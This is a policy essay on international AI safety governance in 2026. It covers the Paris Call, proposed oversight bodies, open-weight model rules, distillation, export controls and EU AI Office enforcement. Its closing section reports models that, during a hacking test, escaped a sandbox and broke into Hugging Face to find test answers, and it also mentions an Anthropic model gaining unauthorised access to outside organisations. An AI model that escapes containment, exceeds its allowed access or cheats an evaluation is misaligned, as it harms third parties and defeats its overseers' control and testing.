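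The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026, includes governments and developers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only the Canadian list includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

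*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Neither list includes SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. Of the five developers with the largest estimated compute use in December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and they accounted for slightly less than half of the five's total.

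The developers' firmest promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That limit matters for open-weight models. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They make a weaker promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now keeps evaluators out could argue that it may continue to do so.

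The text contributes most to common evidence. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They do not define a frontier model, so there is no common scope. Developers must follow safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so a country may adopt a neighbour's standard but does not have to. The signatories see value in exchanging information about serious incidents, but their only commitment on shared follow-up is to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

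Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and also points out that it contains no shared risk limits. A company could therefore honour the text while releasing a model that another signatory considered too dangerous. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The official texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

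Several governments want a permanent institution to oversee frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. According to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the body would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities (this article gives the number of countries as 20). The leaders asked governments only to explore the idea. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026).

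Canada's version is a Technology Stability Board. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the country's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before release, while Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. These would be very different bodies, because the Financial Stability Board doesn't approve banks or their products. It coordinates standards, reviews whether its members apply them, and publishes a list of the world's most important banks, which national supervisors then hold to higher capital requirements.

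A board built on that example could list the most important AI developers and press governments to supervise them. To evaluate models before release, it would need its own testers and access to unreleased models, and it could delay a release only if governments agreed to wait for its findings. On 3 December Solomon said that the need for a board was urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*), but the board does not yet exist and imposes no obligations.

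After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). This narrower agreement would provide some shared follow-up, but no common scope, common evidence or recognition. A warning about an escaped agent can be useful even if the two governments disagree about every rule for building agents.

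### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much stronger arrangement, in which an international organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for how a state regulates civilian AI and check whether the state applies them. Each government would continue to license, inspect and punish its own developers.

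Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions. For example, a country that let its developers train frontier models without any safety tests would lose its certificate. Its AI companies would then lose customers in the certified countries and find it harder to buy chips for the next model.

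The proposal has precedents in aviation and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose authorities fall short of international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold, estimates that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when it is added to the list. So certification can put pressure on governments even if the issuing organisation cannot force them to comply.

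This would spread oversight more widely than a single global licensing agency would, because each state would keep its own regulator. But it could leave fewer countries able to build frontier AI. A poor country might lose access to chips because it lacked the staff to run a regulator that met the standard, even if none of its companies had done anything dangerous. Military AI would also remain outside the system.

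The trade sanctions depend on which countries join. Without the United States, members would not control Nvidia's chips or have access to the largest AI developers. They would still have some leverage, since the Netherlands is home to ASML and Japan makes other equipment for chip factories. Both countries signed the Paris Call, but nothing in it commits them to use that leverage.

### Whether common rules spread control

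Common rules make it easier for developers to sell in more countries, which benefits small countries as well as small companies. A developer would skip a market offering only €500,000 in profit if it had to spend €1 million on separate tests. It would enter if recognition of its existing tests cost €100,000, giving customers there one more supplier. But these savings hardly affect who can build a frontier model, because a $1 billion training run costs the same however many authorities accept the safety report.

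A common system might also end up with the weakest standard. Suppose five authorities each wrongly approve a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the model needs separate approval everywhere, the chance that all five approve it is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. If the developer can apply to one authority after another and a single approval counts everywhere, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

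Governments can bring the risk back to 10 percent by naming one authority for each developer, such as the one in its home country. Separate approvals can also keep safe models out of some countries. If each authority wrongly refuses a safe model 10 percent of the time, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one country goes without it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of countries relying on another country's approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft in 2017 after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, and other authorities relied heavily on its work. Two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU the next day, both before the United States. European regulators then carried out their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the Americans did. Accepting the US approval had spread one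 authority's mistake to other countries, but those with emergency powers and their own engineers could reverse the decision. Few governments have comparable staff for frontier AI.

Another reply to the worry about weak standards is that companies sometimes follow the strictest rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies adopt EU rules worldwide because separate products would cost more. This should work reasonably well for safety features that a developer trains into a model it sells everywhere. It works less well for disclosure, since a developer can send the AI Office a full report and give other governments a short one. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. An agreement that sets a minimum and lets members go further, as the Chicago Convention does for aircraft, is therefore safer than hoping companies will choose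 the strictest rule.

Common rules can also disadvantage countries that stay outside. Chen and Mattoo (2008) found in *Regionalism in Standards* that trade agreements on a common product standard increased trade among members but could reduce exports from other countries, especially where the common standard was stricter. Mutual recognition more often helped outsiders too, unless it applied only to goods made in member countries. This suggests that members of an AI agreement should recognise each other's tests of any developer's model, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese or Indian company could then use one approval in every member country, as a French company could.

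The largest developers might write the common rules to suit themselves. One international text is a more valuable lobbying target than ten national ones, because a favorable sentence in it applies in all ten markets. The weakest clause of the Paris Call, on outside evaluation, does not change existing practices, which suits companies that like their current arrangements. But most of the companies that signed are much smaller than the leaders. Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face have different interests from OpenAI's, and Google and Meta did not sign. Lobbying is more worrying in technical standards, where a small developer may be unable to spare an engineer for two years of committee meetings.

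Interoperable obligations therefore spread market access and information more than the ability to build frontier models. Macron told the United Nations in September 2026 that countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Shared evidence would help them do that, particularly countries like Sierra Leone, which gives up little by relying on British tests it could not have run itself. Governments that want more developers would need to pay for them. 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* that Macron also proposed that countries pool money and compute to develop an open-source frontier model.

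### Why the US government rejects international oversight

President Donald Trump's main argument is economic. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026), and that the Justice Department would keep a close watch on AI. He also distrusts warnings of AI disaster. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes how he compared them to earlier predictions about climate change.

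His officials add an argument about sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He argued that nothing justified pausing development or creating global structures to limit it, and that countries should make their own rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. A year earlier, he had rejected UN control of American AI policy in a speech that The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI* praised.

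The State Department has offered an alternative called "innovation sovereignty". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented it in June 2026 as cooperation among free-market economies that treats AI as an opportunity first, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also argued that countries should not try to rebuild every layer of the supply chain at home.

The sovereignty argument has some force against a body that could stop a release. Most of its members would have no frontier developer, so they could vote for delays that would mainly hurt American and Chinese companies. The argument is much weaker against recognition of foreign tests, since the United States already accepts foreign inspections of medicines and belongs to the Financial Stability Board. The economic argument also applies mostly to restrictions. An agreement that let one safety report count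 in ten countries would make it cheaper for American developers to expand abroad.

Some of those developers want additional common rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that, at the same Security Council meeting, Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

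OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the Paris Call without the US government signing it, but they must still follow that government's orders. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two best models. An evaluator in London or Tokyo would have lost access along with everyone else, regardless of what Anthropic had promised them.

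## Open-weight models under each kind of rule

The June order would have had much less effect on an open-weight model. Evaluators in London and Tokyo who had already downloaded the weights could have kept testing them, and so could the people the order was meant to exclude. Most safety rules assume that a developer can still intervene once people are using its model, but the developer of an open-weight model mostly can't.

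### Duties that survive release

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights largely agree. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

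| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Possible | Possible, but not on copies that others have modified in private |
| Document the model | Possible | Possible |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Possible | Only in new versions |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless |
| Report incidents | Possible | Only those the developer hears about |
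| Screen users and monitor use | Possible for testers | Only on the developer's own service |
| Recall the model or shut it down | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |

Testing has to cover more when the weights will be public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get around built-in safeguards by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. An article on Tech Policy Press says this sometimes takes only minutes. In its example, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A test of the original model's refusals would not have predicted that answer, whether or not it was usable.

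Developers can deal with this by training their own model for dangerous tasks before release and testing how capable it becomes. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for "high" capability.

The test also has to be more reliable, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a test misses a danger that would cause $10 million of harm a month. If a closed developer notices and withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is $0.5 million. If people keep using an open model for two years, the expected harm is $12 million. The chance of a miss would have to fall to one in 480 to reduce that to $0.5 million. These figures are invented and leave out the benefits of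 release, such as letting defenders study and use the same model as attackers, a benefit stressed in the industry letter.

### What each design can do

A licensing authority can normally revoke a licence. Revoking an open-weight developer's licence would stop its next release and its own service, but not the copies already in circulation. The authority therefore has to resolve all its concerns before release, and a cautious one will probably refuse more open models than closed ones. A licence that requires its holder to monitor every user rules out open weights, even if it doesn't mention them. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

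A government could also license the companies that run open models for others. *Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should target whoever controls the relevant decision, and that a release should be blocked only if rules on products and use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Cloud companies can screen customers and switch models off, so they could take over duties that the original developer can no longer perform. But this would not reach people who run models on their own machines, and it would give the big cloud companies more control over models they didn't build.

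In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably does not cover weights themselves. They still regard restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a government block on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

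Common obligations suit open models better, at least at the testing stage. Any country's safety institute can download the weights and repeat another institute's tests without asking the developer, which makes foreign results easier to trust. Dealing with problems found after release is harder. If the French regulator discovers that a test was faulty, it can warn the Canadian and Japanese regulators, but none of the three can recall the model. They can only tell hosting companies in their own countries to take it down.

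When national rules differ, one permissive country can make an open model available in all the others. In the earlier example of five authorities, a dangerous closed model had almost no chance of getting separate approval everywhere. An open model needs only one approval, because people in the other four countries can then download it. Its chance of getting that approval is 41 percent if the developer can try all five authorities, even if none recognises another's decision. In practice, most developers can't choose among authorities this way, because they must obey the law of their home country. For most other countries, American and Chinese rules on release may matter more than their own.

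### The law in the EU, the US and China

The EU's AI Act partly exempts free and open-source models. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

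Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models that cost money and models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies with many users. Meta's licence for its Llama models seems to fail this test, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

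Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They then have essentially the same duties as OpenAI or Google, although the Code of Practice stops requiring them to protect the weights against theft once the weights are public. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, so these duties would apply only if the Commission designated it individually.

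Under the guidelines, a company that modifies an open model generally becomes legally responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Someone who removes the safeguards in a few minutes uses far less compute than that, so they would generally not become responsible for the new version.

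American federal rules have mostly not restricted open-weight models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not control open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies.

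China moved towards more control in October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a model would need a licence if it used at least 10²⁶ training operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on public evaluations. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

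The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect Kimi K3. A new model with as many parameters would need a licence, although the commerce ministry lists new open-source releases among the cases eligible for automatic licensing. Companies have had to register such exports since 16 October, when the rest of the proposal was still open for comment. A week later, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release of some of its models.

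AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposed controls do not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. Beijing would therefore supervise open weights, which it cannot recall once they are released, and leave hosted services alone. Washington did nearly the reverse when it cut off Anthropic's hosted models in June and then left American open weights out of its review. The Chinese approach makes more sense for safety, because a government can still shut down a hosted service that turns out to be dangerous. It would also give Beijing a say over most of the world's best open models. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese authorities had already discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

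### When a duty of openness backfires

A government could require openness to spread control of AI more widely. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to show how this could leave people worse off.

In their model, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, and one customer, the deployer, adapts it into an application. A rival developer offers a cheap alternative in the second period. The incumbent first chooses a high or low fee, *w*, and its degree of openness, η, which covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. The deployer then chooses how much to adapt the application, *Q*, at a cost of *cQ*²/(1 + η), where *c* is a constant. If each unit of use earns the deployer θ, its most profitable choice is

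Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

A lower fee and greater openness both lead to more adaptation, and therefore to a better application.

In the second period, the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch to the rival. Experience with the incumbent's model reduces the cost of adapting that model again by a factor of 1 + *kQ*, where *k* measures how much the deployer learns from use. Whatever the incumbent has published reduces the cost of adapting the rival's model by a factor of 1 + η. If the fees are equal, the deployer stays when *kQ* ≥ η.

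The incumbent's best strategy depends on *k*. The table shows one of the paper's examples, with θ = 5, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strategy | *k* | First fee | Openness | Adaptation, period 1 | Adaptation, period 2 | Deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Below 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Switches |
| Defend | 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 7.8 | Stays |
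| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it *harvests*: it opens its model completely, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. When learning is stronger, it *defends* by keeping the high fee but publishing less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt. When learning is stronger still, it *dominates* by charging the low fee, which attracts so much use that the deployer's experience outweighs what the incumbent publishes.

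A duty of full openness changes nothing under Harvest and helps a lot under Defend, where total welfare (everyone's profits plus the benefit to users) rises from 59 to 154 at *k* = 0.22. Under Dominate, the deployer will leave if full openness is required, so the incumbent has no reason to keep its fee low. It raises the fee to 2.5, and first-period adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1. At *k* = 0.26, welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call such a loss an *openness trap*.

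The trap is small in this example. Solving the equations for other values of *k* shows that it appears only when *k* is above about 0.257. The analysis stops at *k* = 0.267, where the loss is still less than 9 percent. Other parameters could make the trap larger or remove it.

The analysis also depends on the strong assumptions that the two AI models are equally capable, the rival's model is always available at the low fee, and the deployer considers only its current profit. It leaves out research spending, safety and the cost of compliance. It also assumes that none of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model, and Xu and colleagues find that the trap can disappear if some does.

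The assumption that the incumbent controls the fee is the most doubtful one for open weights. Xu and colleagues are thinking of companies like Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them. But anyone with servers can host published weights, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) observes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. An incumbent that raised its fee fivefold would lose its customers to other hosts. It might also be unable to pay for its next model, which could do more damage than the trap.

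### A safe harbour for American open weights

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes to reward openness rather than require it. Leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, laboratories would get this protection only if they released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

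The institute argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. Meta's record supports this. It made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026, as Xu and colleagues note.

The best objection to a release schedule is that it puts pressure on a safety decision that no one can reverse. If failing an evaluation put a laboratory's legal protection at risk, the laboratory would want its model to pass, and a government eager to compete with China might want that too. Laboratories could also refuse the deal, and one with a valuable lead might well prefer keeping its secrets to gaining the safe harbour. Laboratories keep even old models closed partly because they fear distillation, and anyone can distil a published model without an account.

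### How much distillation explains

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which can include worked reasoning or records of that other model using software. Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation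 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The published numbers don't show how much distillation improved Chinese models. If the 16 million Claude exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese companies averaged 5,000 tokens each, they contained 80 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, nearly 200 times as many, so distilled answers of this kind could not have replaced ordinary training. They could still matter a lot in the final stages of training, when a model learns to work through long problems and a small amount of good data has a large effect.

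If Washington is right that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, American developers could slow them considerably by policing their own accounts, and the gap should then widen. The gap should barely change if distillation is only one factor. According to Just Security, Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but favours policies against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. Such policies would not affect open models from Mistral or Nvidia.

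### Export controls at chokepoints

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are what a developer needs to train its next model, such as chips, rented compute and outputs from stronger models.

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), restricts shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this includes companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese developer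 can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The legal basis for controlling access to models is less certain, even though the government used such controls against Anthropic in June. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the American think tank IAPS, says the House-passed version of the bill of that name could give the Commerce Department clear authority over access to American models.

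Compute controls are hard to apply to open-weight models, mainly because followers need much less compute than leaders. A control tight enough to stop a model like Kimi K2.5 would have to block very small amounts of rented capacity. Chip controls also affect developers whether or not they will publish their weights. They may delay the next open model but don't affect existing ones.

### Whether a ban could work

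In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban covers.

A government could forbid its own developers to publish weights, and the ban would be easy to enforce because few companies can train a frontier model. But an American ban would leave Chinese developers free to publish. Another article in Just Security argues that it would steer the world's governments, universities and startups towards Chinese models without slowing China down.

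The United States could also restrict foreign models. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could impose sanctions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) presents this mainly as a trade argument, in which the administration treats free Chinese models as a form of dumping.

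Large companies would obey a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and Hugging Face could remove the files from its website, but individuals could still copy them. The weights of Kimi K3 take a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. The ban would therefore stop a bank from using these models but probably not a competent criminal, and the safety argument for a ban is mainly about stopping such criminals.

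A ban on new open-weight releases would work much better if the United States and China both adopted it, since most of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run but sees no need for an immediate ban. It argues that the best closed models are about six months ahead, so if they are under control, they can serve as a warning before open models become equally dangerous. The warning helps only if companies and governments can prepare in six months and closed developers share what they find.

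A ban would also help the companies that sell closed models. Axios reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say tighter scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei has stressed that Anthropic never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

### Which powers openness spreads

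Publishing a model's weights spreads the power to change it more than it spreads any other power over the model. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The developer also loses the power to withhold the published version or shut it down everywhere. The licence still sets conditions on use, but the developer can't easily enforce them against people who run the model in private.

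Open weights do much less to spread the ability to build frontier models. A company that has a model's weights avoids the cost of training that model, but it still can't afford to train the next one. The developer may not release the next one's weights, as Meta's change of course with Muse Spark shows. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will only swap one dependency for another.

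Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them to hold the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $540,000, before servers and electricity. Some open models can run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), but these are much smaller than Kimi K3. Most users of a model near the frontier therefore depend on a cloud company.

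The November chip rule may strengthen American cloud companies' position. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts shipments to American companies that meet its reporting requirements. A Brazilian business that wants to run a Chinese open model may therefore find it easiest to rent machines from Amazon or Microsoft.

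## When national rules differ: gaps in safety and accountability

A Brazilian business that runs a Chinese open model on an American company's machines depends on decisions by three governments, none of which has to act on what the others find. National rules can differ in which companies they cover, what they require of those companies, who can inspect them and what happens after a breach. Two countries may agree on one of these points and differ widely on another.

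### Five regimes

The table compares the rules for developers of general-purpose models in late 2026.

| | Who is covered | What they owe | Who can inspect | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; above the threshold, also tests, security and incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
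| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| South Korea | AI businesses, with safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment and incident monitoring above the threshold | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
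| Japan | AI businesses in general | Cooperation with government policy | Government can study harmful cases and give advice | None |
| UK | No general AI statute | Voluntary testing | AISI, with the developer's consent | None specific to frontier AI |

The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has extra duties in the EU, but the model is below South Korea's threshold. Above 10²⁶ operations, the two laws require broadly similar work, but the EU's maximum fines are far higher. The EU could fine a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue up to $1.95 billion, nearly 100,000 times South Korea's maximum. South Korea's science ministry has also said it will not fine anyone for at least the first year of the law, which took effect in January 2026.

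Legal powers and technical skill don't always go together. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and tests many of the leading models, but it can't require a developer to submit a model.

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Both also have gaps in their coverage of unreleased models. China's rules on generative AI exclude models not offered to the public, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

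### Enforcement in the European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity: demanding documents and information, evaluating a model, and requiring the developer to fix problems. In serious cases the office can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm WSGR, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

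Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing to answer a request is itself punishable. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A company's maximum fine is 3 percent of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, so the maximum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15 percent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small developer would probably pay much less than the maximum.

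The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Future Society assumed that a developer's own testing would take five people three months. If a thorough evaluation by the unit took the same effort, it could evaluate about 28 models a year if it did nothing else. That might be enough for the leading developers' main releases, but not for every version and follow-up.

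The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

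In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient.

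According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked more questions in November: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office had announced no fines by late November. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own statements, such as those about compute use and test results, and asked for staff who can check them.

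Enforcement is less advanced for companies that put AI into products such as hiring software. National authorities will enforce most of these rules, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The EU has also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

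### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) later found that the models had exploited an unknown flaw in a program inside the sandbox, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

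Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of its teams had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

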